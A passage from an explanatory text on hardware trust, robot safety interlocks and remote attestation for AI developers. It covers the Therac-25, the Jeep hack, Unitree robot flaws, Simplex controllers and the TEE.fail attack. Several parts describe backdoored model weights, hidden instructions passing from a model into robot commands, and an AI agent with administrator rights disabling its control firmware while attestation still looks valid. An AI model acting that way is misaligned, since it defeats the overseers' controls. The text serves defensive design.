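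Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside firm had examined its boards and found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, one of the experts who later reviewed Eclypsium's work for CNN, had explained hardware implants to Bloomberg. He said on the podcast Risky Business that he was uneasy about the story because the published details closely matched his hypothetical examples.

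Bloomberg stood by its report and published a follow-up in 2021, which Supermicro again denied. Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. If thousands of servers had contained an extra chip, an owner or researcher would probably have found one by now, and would have had good reason to show it. The report is hard to dismiss altogether because it had so many sources, but without a board to examine, a developer shouldn't treat it as a precedent.

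The story also describes an expensive way to reach the BMC. An attacker who can exploit one of the firmware flaws in Moore's survey has little need to alter a circuit board. For most AI developers, accidental defects in purchased parts are probably a more pressing problem than Trojans.

### Encryption left to the drive

A well-documented mistake of this kind affected self-encrypting solid-state drives, which use a key to scramble everything written to them. The drive should store that key in a form that is useless without the owner's password, so that a thief who takes the drive apart still can't read the data.

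In *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2018), Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel, then at Radboud University, analysed the firmware of seven self-encrypting drives from Crucial and Samsung. On several of them, the encryption key didn't depend on the password. The firmware compared the password with a stored value and then used a key it could already read. Someone who had the drive and could change its firmware could therefore bypass the comparison and read the data. Not every model failed under every security setting.

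The flaw also affected people who thought that Windows was encrypting their data. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, could encrypt data on the main processor, but if a drive reported that it supported suitable hardware encryption, BitLocker left the work to the drive by default. The user still saw that BitLocker was on, and an inspector could have reviewed BitLocker's encryption code without finding a fault, because that code wasn't encrypting the data. The drive's password check had failed, and Microsoft had wrongly assumed that a drive that offered encryption would do it properly.

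Delegating encryption to the drive was reasonable in principle. A drive can encrypt data without slowing the main processor, and its key doesn't have to sit in main memory, where a device with open DMA could read it. Meijer and van Gastel accepted that hardware encryption could in theory be as good as software encryption or better. Microsoft's mistake was to make it the default without a way to tell which drives did it well.

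In November 2018 Microsoft published instructions for making BitLocker use software encryption. If a drive was already relying on its own encryption, the owner had to change the setting, turn BitLocker off and encrypt the drive again. In September 2019 Microsoft made software encryption the default for newly encrypted drives. Drives that were already encrypted kept their existing method, so a computer set up before the change could install every update and still depend on a drive's faulty encryption.

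The same question arises on the rented server, where disk encryption may be all that protects the control firmware's files if someone starts the machine from another disk image. That protection is only as good as the component that does the encrypting, which could be the operating system or the drive. A report that encryption is "on" doesn't show which one it is, so the developer has to check.

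## Vehicles, medical machines and robots built from several suppliers' parts

Microsoft relied on drives for a protective job that Windows could have done in software. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made radiation therapy machines, instead moved protective jobs from hardware to software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, its Therac-25 machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died.

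### The interlocks AECL left out of the Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could reach the patient at nearly full strength.

An interlock physically prevents a dangerous action unless a safety condition holds. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces how the Therac-25 came to have fewer interlocks than its predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Those machines were older French designs with a computer added for convenience. Their hardware could work without the computer, and they kept the usual interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam,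 and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start, relied more on software for these functions, and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justifying the figure.

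Some of the Therac-25's software came from the earlier machines. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same software error that investigators linked to the deaths of patients in Tyler, Texas. Nobody recognised the problem until after the Therac-25 accidents, because the Therac-20's interlocks had prevented any injury. Its years of safe treatment were evidence only about the software and interlocks together, so that record no longer applied when AECL left the interlocks out of the Therac-25. The software's own checks before treatment were the boundary that failed, and AECL had wrongly assumed that well-used software could do the interlocks' job.

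AECL was slow to accept that the machine was at fault. After the first overdose, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers replied three days later that it could not. After the second, AECL blamed a small switch, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure. It claimed that changing the switch had made the machine 100,000 times safer. Four more overdoses followed. The intense beam saturated the machine's radiation sensors, so they indicated a low dose.

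In February 1987 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stops the beam after one pulse if the radiation reaches an unsafe level, whatever the cause. Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official who wrote afterwards that the agency couldn't be certain that every dangerous software error was gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. That seems a reasonable standard for any machine whose software is too complex to verify.

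AECL was responsible for both the hardware and the software of the Therac-25, so a single maker can make this mistake. Buying parts from other firms makes it more likely. AECL could have looked up what the Therac-20's interlocks did, but a robot developer who replaces one purchased motor controller with another may not know which errors the old one had kept from causing harm.

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation and that only partial information exists about how AECL developed and managed the software.

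### How a Jeep's entertainment unit reached its brakes

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek disabled a Jeep Cherokee's transmission over the internet while a Wired journalist was driving it on a motorway. They later disabled its brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch (Scientific American, *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*).

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) showed that an attacker could affect how an unmodified 2014 Cherokee drove without being in or near it. Researchers had shown since 2010 that someone who could send messages on a car's internal network could affect how it drove, but critics had answered that an attacker would need to be in or near the car.

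The route began in the entertainment unit, which the electronics firm Harman had built. The unit had a mobile connection through the US phone company Sprint, and eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* reports that such connections were typically on by default. Cadence, a chip-design software company, reported in a blog post about a talk by Miller that the unit's main processor, which had the radio connection, couldn't send messages on the vehicle's network, but a second chip in the unit could.

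That network was a CAN bus, the standard way for a car's parts to exchange messages. Foster (2015) says that all modern cars rely on it and that the law requires interfaces into it. CAN is a broadcast network, so every part on it receives every message. A message carries a label for its content but nothing that proves who sent it.

Each designer seems to have relied on a different boundary:

| Part | What its designer relied on | Why that failed |
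|---|---|---|
| Entertainment unit | The phone network would keep strangers out | Sprint blocked outside traffic but let one Sprint device contact another |
| Chip on the vehicle network | Its firmware would be the manufacturer's | It accepted altered firmware from the unit's main processor |
| Brakes, transmission and steering | Only legitimate parts would send commands | The network couldn't identify the sender |

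None of these decisions looks absurd on its own. The separation into two chips gave real protection, because Miller and Valasek could do little more than control the radio until they got past it. But the brakes could not reject a command from a compromised unit, even if their own firmware followed its specification perfectly.

Some checks in the receiving parts limited the harm. A press account quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015) describes attacks that worked only at lower speeds, and the researchers could turn the steering wheel only in reverse. CERT/CC noted that the cars' safety systems mitigated this type of attack but didn't fully prevent it.

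Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles and gave owners a software update on a USB drive. Sprint blocked the attack traffic on its network, which protected cars whose owners hadn't yet installed the update. These were sensible first steps that made the cars harder to break into from outside, but they didn't change which commands the brakes would accept.

Many carmakers now go further and put a gateway between the entertainment system and the parts that drive the car, so that only approved kinds of message can cross. UN Regulation No. 155, adopted in 2020, requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks across the whole vehicle, including risks from suppliers. The carmaker is therefore responsible for checking what each part's designers assumed about the other parts, which nobody seems to have done adequately for the Jeep.

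### Broken contracts between a robot's parts

In some newer robots, a language or vision model chooses the goals, and sometimes the movements, while purchased motors and controllers move the joints. Feng and colleagues use their four layers, from physical parts up to cloud services, to trace how a fault in one layer can cause harm in another. They argue that the main risk is a broken contract between modules, more than a weakness in any single module. The contract can concern meaning, timing or physics.

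A contract about what modules' messages mean might fail if a vision module reports "no obstacle recognised" and the planner treats this as "no obstacle present". The robot could then hit a glass door even if the vision module had passed every accuracy test.

A message can cause errors by arriving late, even when its content is correct. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s that acts on a position 0.2 seconds old is 30 centimetres from its calculated position. Feng and colleagues cite experiments in which small delays made robots deviate from their intended motion without triggering any fail-safe.

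The physical contract covers what the machine can physically do. If a planner's calculations use a braking rate of 1.5 m/s² but a heavy load halves the robot's actual rate, the robot will stop too late even though every braking command is valid. The unexpected motion changes what the robot's sensors detect next, so the AI model plans from a situation its earlier plan didn't predict.

One experiment in the survey examined the step that turns a model's output into robot commands. Hidden instructions planted in a model could pass through this step and move the robot if they matched the command format, while instructions in ordinary language often didn't get through. The step filtered output by format, so it couldn't distinguish a correctly formatted harmful command from a useful one.

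Feng and colleagues recommend treating the model's output as an untrusted suggestion that a separate component must check before anything moves. This is good advice about the AI model, but it doesn't protect the parts below the checker. Their survey also describes how someone who has compromised a motor controller could switch off its internal limits and override the collision avoidance above it. These chains of failure are illustrations drawn from published experiments, so they show what can happen but not how often.

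### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

The Chinese manufacturer Unitree sells robot dogs and humanoids at prices many laboratories can afford. Mayoral-Vilches took apart its G1 humanoid for *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) and found that it combined a Rockchip processor, SK hynix memory and Foresee storage. The robot's open-source communication software had been out of support since May 2023.

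The G1 he studied has two computers. Unitree's software controls the robot's movement from one, called the Locomotion PC, while research customers normally run their own programs on the other. Even if a customer's program set a speed limit correctly, someone who controlled the Locomotion PC could exceed it.

Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot security company, so he has a commercial interest in finding problems. Still, he called the G1's security design probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot. He also found that the robot sent data about its state to outside servers without the user's explicit consent, and that one layer of its encryption used the same key on every G1. When comparing the G1 with other robots, he credited it with having no hard-coded secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the shared key.

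Two other researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had already found a backdoor in an older robot dog, the Go1. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found a public web service could see the dogs' locations and camera feeds without logging in. If an owner had kept the default password, an outsider could also control the dog.

In September 2025 they and a colleague disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. The robots relied on built-in keys to admit only authorised users, but those keys had become public. An attacker within range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the affected products share firmware, so the flaw affected both robot dogs and humanoids.

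The researchers and Unitree described the company's response differently. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree wrote on LinkedIn that it had completed "the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. The disclosure timeline in *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), from the security research group AHA!, records that Unitree had said in July that a fix might take years, and that as of 7 October, recent updates still hadn't fixed this flaw. These statements could all be true, since "the majority" need not include this flaw, but an owner who read only Unitree's statement couldn't have known whether it did.

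NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) describes a further problem with the Go2, whose internal message channel accepted instructions from any device on the same network without checking who had sent them. The design relied on much the same false assumption as the Jeep's CAN bus, that any device on the network could be trusted.

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take control of the G1 EDU, the version for researchers and developers. One began over Bluetooth and reached the Locomotion PC. The robot would give its secret key to a nearby device in encrypted form. Only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt the key, and Unitree appears to have relied on this to keep it secret. The encryption was sound, but the service would decrypt the key for any customer with an account, without checking that the customer owned that robot.

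Unitree handled this case much better. Paganini reports in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) that the company added an ownership check within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and that Laflamme considered the cooperation close to ideal. The flaws in the robot itself are harder to repair. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). The Hacker News could not verify that any release fixed the flaws (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

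Laflamme warned that an attacker could disable collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. He demonstrated the attack spreading between only two robots in one room, and nobody has tested whether it could spread through a warehouse.

Mayoral-Vilches points out that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are affordable and available. The number of published flaws is therefore weak evidence that Unitree is unusually careless or that more expensive robots are safer. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) claims that the weaknesses it found in a Go2 reflect structural problems across the industry. A study of one product can't establish that by itself, but other research offers some support. Mayoral-Vilches cites earlier work that found firmware backdoors and login bypasses in industrial robot controllers, and Feng and colleagues cite an internet scan that found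 robots whose sensors and motors outsiders could reach.

### A simple controller that can take over

A developer who can't verify an AI model, or every computer in a robot, can still add a safeguard that needs much less trust. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three parts:

- A complex controller does the useful work. On the warehouse robot, this could be an AI planner that nobody has verified.
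- A simple controller can do very little, perhaps only brake in a straight line, but engineers can verify it thoroughly.
- A switch reads the sensors and decides which controller's commands reach the motors.

The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a shelf. It can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and brake at 1.5 m/s², and the switch checks the situation every 0.1 seconds. The braking distance from a speed v is v² ÷ (2 × 1.5), which is 0.75 metres at the current speed. But waiting until the shelf is 0.75 metres away would be too late, because the AI planner may speed up before the next check:

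1. In 0.1 seconds, the robot could travel 0.155 metres and reach 1.6 m/s.
2. Braking from 1.6 m/s takes another 0.853 metres.
3. The switch must therefore hand over control if the shelf is less than about 1.01 metres away.

The robot takes up to 1.17 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.87 metres in that time, so the switch has to act earlier, when the person is about 2.9 metres away.

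In general, a state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe starting from it. The switch leaves the complex controller in charge only if every state the machine could reach before the next check is recoverable. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. This is true whatever the planner's intentions or competence, so even a planner trying to hit the shelf would lose control of the motors before it could.

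Like the proof of the 0.25 m/s speed limit, the argument relies on assumptions about the rest of the machine. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, it needs about 1.86 metres to stop before the shelf, and a switch set to 1.01 metres will act too late. A motor controller that accelerates harder than its specification allows would also invalidate the calculation.

In a busy aisle where someone is always within 2.9 metres, the robot would hardly move, and its operator would be tempted to reduce the distance setting. It would be better for the robot to drive more slowly near people. At 0.5 m/s, the same calculation gives a distance of just under one metre for an approaching person.

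Feng and colleagues also describe safety filters, which change an unsafe command as little as necessary instead of taking control away, so the robot can slow slightly and continue its task. A filter needs a more detailed model of how the machine moves than a simple braking controller does, so I would choose the braking controller for a robot with poorly documented parts.

### A circuit that cuts motor power without software

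An emergency-stop circuit can work without any computer:

1. A small current flows in a loop through the stop button and any other safety switches.
2. The current powers an electromagnet, which holds the contacts of a heavy-duty relay closed against a spring.
3. The motors' power flows through those contacts.
4. Pressing the button breaks the loop, the spring opens the contacts, and the motors lose power.

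A broken wire in the loop has the same effect as pressing the button, so the most common faults stop the machine. One dangerous exception is a relay whose contacts weld together, so designers often put two relays in series and prevent a restart if either has failed to open.

While the loop is open, no command from the AI model or any of the robot's computers can restore power to the motors. The circuit can only allow or prevent motion, so it can't hold the robot to 0.25 m/s. But a device that measures wheel speed can open the loop when the wheels turn too fast, which provides the independent limit that the speed-limit example needed. This also avoids relying on a person, who might take a second to react while the robot travels another 1.5 metres.

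A machine with a red button may still lack such a circuit, because on some machines the button only sends a message to software, which then signals the motors to stop. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. Even AECL's new shutdown circuit had a software portion, and the FDA asked for a detailed description of that portion.

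Many modern motor controllers have an input called "safe torque off", which makes the controller block power to the motor. It is compact and fast, and when its circuitry is separate from the controller's firmware, it protects well against bad commands and firmware errors. It is a poor defence against a controller that someone has altered, because the safe torque off circuit is inside the controller and could have been altered too. A developer concerned about tampering needs a relay outside the controller.

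### What a safeguard must not share

Suppose the warehouse robot has a Simplex switch running on its main computer and a separate stop circuit with its own wheel-speed sensor. They protect against different failures:

| Failure | Simplex switch on the main computer | Stop circuit with its own speed sensor |
|---|---|---|
| The AI planner asks for a dangerous speed | Protects | Protects above the set speed |
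| Someone alters the main computer's boot firmware | May fail | Protects above the set speed |
| The motor controller ignores braking commands | Fails | Protects above the set speed |
| The robot's lidar misses a person | Fails | Fails unless someone presses the button |

Moving the switch to its own small computer would protect it from altered boot firmware, as long as the main computer couldn't also send commands straight to the motors. This change wouldn't help if the motor controller ignored commands, because both Simplex controllers act through the motor controller.

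Sensors need the same scrutiny, because a second controller that uses the same lidar will miss anyone the lidar misses. The Therac-25's saturated sensors show that even a dedicated safety measurement can fail in the conditions it is meant to detect. Feng and colleagues cite an attack that changed an industrial robot's movements while the monitoring data still looked normal. The wheel-speed sensor therefore needs its own wiring to the stop circuit.

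The power path is easier to inspect, but later modifications can also break it more easily. The relay protects people only if all the motors' power flows through it. If a technician adds a second battery on the motor side of the relay to extend the robot's working day, pressing the stop button will open the contacts but the wheels will keep turning. This is a failure of complete mediation, and a review of the control firmware wouldn't find it because the fault is in the wiring.

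### When cutting the power causes the harm

Switching off the Therac-25's beam was safe because the danger came from the beam. Other machines need power to stay safe:

- A wheeled robot may roll down a ramp. Brakes that springs apply and electricity releases will hold it when the power fails.
- A robot arm may drop what it is carrying. Feng and colleagues warn that releasing a joint lock under a heavy load, or braking suddenly at high speed, can have the same result.
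- A walking humanoid will probably fall over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button.
- A car may stop in fast traffic. In the Jeep demonstration, the journalist described narrowly escaping a lorry after the researchers had disabled the transmission.
- A ventilator must keep working because its patient needs it to breathe.

In robots, engineers can combine the two remedies in a staged stop. The simple controller first brings the machine to rest, lowers the load or makes the humanoid crouch. A hardware timer then cuts the power after, say, two seconds, whether or not the controller has finished.

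Those two seconds are dangerous if the motor controller is faulty. At 1.5 m/s the robot could travel three metres, or further if it accelerated. For a wheeled robot with spring-applied brakes, it therefore makes sense to use the staged stop for ordinary alarms but cut the power at once when the independent sensor detects excessive speed.

A humanoid robot can injure someone nearby either by falling or by continuing to move. Until its makers can show that it will crouch safely even after a controller fails, the most dependable safeguard is to keep people farther away than it can fall or travel before its power is off.

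## Checking remotely what a machine is running

A developer who rents a server in another country can check what it is running through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the code it has loaded. The warehouse robot's developer can open the machine and trace the cable from the battery to the relay, but the developer renting the server can't inspect it in person. Even opening the server's case wouldn't reveal what firmware its chips had loaded.

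Attestation is most useful when something valuable depends on the result. For example, the developer can send encrypted model weights and release the key only after the server passes the check.

### How an accelerator identifies itself

Attestation relies on a private key that software can't copy. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how this works on one of NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different private key into fuses in each chip, keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key. At each full reset, the chip generates a second key for signing reports and uses the first to certify it.

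As a device starts, it takes a hash of each component it loads, which engineers call a measurement. Many platforms combine these hashes in a protected register:

> new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Suppose a machine loads components A, B and C in that order. If someone has altered B, the register's value will be different from B onward. The altered B can't hide this, because the machine hashes B before running it, and software can add to the register but can't reset it without a restart.

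The check on the H100 then works roughly like this:

1. A verifier, which can be NVIDIA's online service or the customer's own software, obtains a random number of at least 128 bits, called the challenge.
2. The accelerator puts the challenge and its measurements into a report and signs it.
3. The verifier follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's own and confirms that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them.
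4. It checks the signature and confirms that the report contains the right challenge.
5. It compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values for that accelerator model and driver version.

Without the challenge, someone could record a valid report, change the firmware, and send the old report to every verifier from then on. A customer who uses NVIDIA's service also has to trust that service. Checking locally avoids this, but Nertney warns that local information about revoked certificates may be out of date.

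### One server, several reports

The accelerator's report covers only the accelerator. For a server with NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators and an Intel processor, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes two reports, one from the processor about the software it started and one from the accelerator. Intel acknowledges that collecting evidence from two services is difficult for customers, and offers a combined service with NVIDIA. The combined service saves work, but the customer still depends on both companies' keys.

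A full check of the rented server would need more reports, and some parts may be unable to produce one:

| Part | Who vouches for it | What the report can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Intel or AMD | Its own firmware version and the software it started in a protected area |
| Accelerators | NVIDIA | Their firmware and settings |
| BMC and boot firmware | The server's manufacturer | The code on the server board |
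| Network card | The card's maker | The card's firmware |

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the standards body DMTF, defines the messages a device uses to present its certificates, answer a challenge, report its measurements and set up an encrypted connection. One verifier can therefore check devices from several manufacturers in the same way. NVIDIA's accelerators, for instance, use SPDM. The standard doesn't define which measurements are acceptable, so each supplier still has to publish reference values.

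The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, ties a device's keys to its code. The device starts with a unique secret. Before it runs its first firmware, it calculates:

> firmware's secret = one-way function(device's secret, hash of the firmware)

DICE then blocks access to the original secret until the next reset. The firmware derives its keys from the secret it received, so altered firmware gets different keys and can't sign as the original. DICE needs very little hardware, so it suits small parts such as motor controllers. A motor controller with DICE and SPDM could give the warehouse robot's main computer good evidence about its firmware. The controller would still accept commands through its service port if the approved firmware allowed that.

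Even a complete set of valid reports isn't enough unless they all come from the same server. Otherwise, someone could combine a processor's report from one machine with an accelerator's report from another.

### What a protected area keeps out

On servers, a trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA extends this protection to its accelerators.

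By default, devices can't reach the virtual machine's protected memory. Software in the virtual machine encrypts data for the accelerator and places it in a shared buffer. The accelerator then copies the data and decrypts it internally. Each transfer carries a tag that depends on its contents, so altering the data in transit causes an error. Newer processors and accelerators can also exchange data directly over an encrypted link. In this mode, the accelerator gives the BMC only basic information about the card's health.

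These measures address several routes around control firmware. A DPU that read the shared buffer would get only encrypted data, and a technician with a BMC account couldn't use the account to read a model from the accelerator. If everything worked as designed, the protections should also block weight changes like the ones Eclypsium demonstrated.

However, the TEE isolates the virtual machine as a whole. If the AI system and the control firmware run in the same virtual machine, the TEE protects them from the hardware's owner but not from each other. An AI agent that gained administrator rights there could switch off the control firmware, and the reports would still be valid.

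The developer could run the control firmware in a separate virtual machine. But the host can stop any virtual machine it runs, and NVIDIA excludes denial of service from the threats it defends against. The host could pause the control firmware while the AI system kept running, so the AI system's virtual machine would need to lose network access whenever the control firmware stopped responding.

### What a valid report leaves open

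As with secure boot, approved code may still have flaws. Boot firmware containing the 16-year-old EDK II error would have matched the reference values all that time. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that even a TEE can't protect data from a flaw in the code running inside it.

Sometimes only the supplier can check what the approved code does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines and signs its measurements, but doesn't publish the source code. A customer can therefore confirm that the firmware is Google's but can't audit what it does. Wheeler's compiler test can't be used here because it requires the source code.

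Other failures involve things that the report doesn't measure. The same post describes tables that the host supplies to tell the operating system about its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the operating system's kernel runs with access to the protected memory. The boundary between the host and the virtual machine failed because its designers had assumed the tables were harmless. According to the post, Google's service supplied the tables without measuring them and published no signed reference values, so a customer couldn't have detected a malicious one. Intel's design can measure the tables if the cloud provider configures it to.

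AMD made a similar mistake. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack disclosed in 2026 that let a malicious host read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. AMD treats a server's boot firmware as untrusted, since the cloud provider controls it. The isolation failed because AMD's design still relied on that firmware to lock some settings that determine where memory requests go.

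The check can also miss changes made after startup, because the measurements usually describe code as the machine loaded it. If an attacker later exploits a flaw to change a program in memory, the measurements stay the same. Repeating the check often may not help, because the new challenge shows that the report is recent, but the measurements in it can still date from startup.

### A signed model file and the weights in use

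The same gap affects AI models. In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies that download models to check digital signatures to confirm that the file they received matches the published one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes their paper: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". If someone adds a backdoor to a signed model and redistributes it, the altered model may pass every test, but the file will no longer match the publisher's signature.

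But a signature, like a hash of the file, can't reveal a later change to the weights in memory. It also doesn't help if the publisher's own training process introduced the backdoor before anyone signed the file.

Attestation can link the model file to the running system at the time of loading. If the report shows that the server loaded a program that the developer knows will refuse any model without the right signature, the developer has good evidence that the correct weights were in memory when loading finished. After that, whether the weights stay unchanged depends on the memory protection.

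Encryption alone may not protect data from changes. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that the encryption hardware lost its integrity and replay protection in the move from PC processors to server processors. The Intel servers they tested encrypt data in blocks of 16 bytes, and flipping one bit of an encrypted block makes the whole block decrypt to nonsense. If the block held part of a model, eight 16-bit weights would change, and the program would use the new values unless a separate integrity check caught the error.

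### How TEE.fail exposed signing keys

A report can be trusted only if nobody else has the key that signed it. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues showed that they could extract such a key from a fully updated Intel server.

A processor with a TEE encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. TEE.fail showed that a device placed between the processor and a module can record this traffic on DDR5, the memory used in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device in TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 to build, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools.

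The recordings were useful because the encryption was deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value while the encryption key stays the same. If a memory location holds only "yes" or "no", an observer can't decrypt it but can see when the answer changes. Learning the answer once then reveals all the others. Repeated values also gave away a secret signing key while the processor was using it. The memory encryption failed because its designers had assumed that nobody would watch the encrypted traffic at close range.

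Intel's earlier TEE for PCs didn't have this weakness. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that this TEE varied the encryption on every write, and that Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. It could also protect far less memory; Chuang and colleagues report that the limit later rose from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel therefore gave up some protection to make TEEs practical for large workloads such as AI models.

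With the Intel key, the team could sign reports about any software on any computer, even one without TEE protection. Intel's verification rated the machine that had supplied the key as fully up to date. The verification relied on the false assumption that only a genuine processor running Intel's own attestation software could produce a valid signature.

On AMD hardware, the team instead extracted a program's signing keys from a confidential virtual machine, despite a newer AMD feature meant to hide encrypted memory from a malicious host. Because the keys belonged to the program, the experiment broke the secrecy of AMD's TEE but did not necessarily let the team forge AMD's reports.

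*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a later paper (2026), describes extracting the root secret behind the attestation key on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation. The attack used software alone, so physical security around the machines wouldn't have prevented it.

### A genuine accelerator report with nothing behind it

NVIDIA's accelerators also lost their protection in the TEE.fail experiments, although the researchers extracted no key from them. On the Hopper and Blackwell generations, the confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor with a TEE of its own. The customer's confidence in the accelerator rests on a chain:

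1. The accelerator's signature shows that a genuine NVIDIA accelerator produced the report.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine collects the report and sets up the encrypted connection to the accelerator.
3. The processor's report shows that this software is the approved version.
4. The customer therefore believes that the accelerator is connected to the protected virtual machine and is processing the customer's data.

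A forged processor report breaks the third step, because nothing then shows that trustworthy software collected the accelerator's report, or even that the accelerator is in the same machine. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They tested two applications, including one for chatting with a language model, and both passed NVIDIA's checks while running without TEE protection.

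SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers as calling confidential virtual machines the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's system. NVIDIA vouches only for the accelerator, though a customer who sees a valid NVIDIA certificate could easily think that the company vouches for the whole arrangement.

The rest of the system is hard for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study that reconstructed how NVIDIA's protection works, describes the protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A lack of published flaws in one part would therefore be only weak evidence that the part is sound.

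### When a customer can accept the manufacturers' exclusions

Intel and AMD responded that TEE.fail was outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to withstand. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and still excludes such physical attacks from its threat model. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

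NVIDIA's position is less clear. In the white paper, which predates TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including attacks by devices that intercept traffic on memory buses. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" without saying how the two differ. They also leave protection of the server's main memory to the processor's manufacturer. A customer could read NVIDIA's goals and expect protection against a device like TEE.fail's, although the companies responsible for protecting that memory exclude such attacks.

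A manufacturer may still respond to an attack that it excludes from its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates released in December 2025 for another attack that required physical access, even though AMD considered that attack outside its threat model. TEE.fail is harder to fix because Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption hardware.

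For a server in a large cloud company's data centre, the exclusion is reasonable. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's sites. An attacker would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a particular server and leave with the data without anyone noticing or reporting it. A developer who trusts the company to run its building properly still gains a lot from a TEE, which protects against other tenants, a compromised host operating system and administrators who work remotely.

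The exclusion defeats the purpose when the customer uses the TEE to avoid trusting whoever has the machine. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a server that produces a valid report. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator on one such network, BuilderNet, could have extracted secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection.

AI developers can be in the same position. They may rent cheap accelerators from a small company they know nothing about, or install a valuable model on a customer's servers. The warehouse robot always operates in someone else's building. According to the Ritual engineer, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so a developer should ask who could spend 15 minutes alone with the machine and what they would gain. A valid report isn't enough if a stranger could get that much time with a machine holding a model worth millions.

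A government with legal power over the landlord is a harder case. The engineer points out that it could force the landlord to use its control of the firmware and network to give access quietly, without anyone breaking in. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft concerns attacks by the most capable states, consider the industry's exclusion of physical attacks a gap and call for tamper protection on the accelerators themselves.

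### Proof of who manages the machine

An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where a server is or who controls it, so a machine in a guarded data centre and an identical one on an attacker's workbench can produce equally valid reports. Hardware fixes will probably take years, so several companies and researchers are instead trying to find ways to verify a server's location and who controls it.

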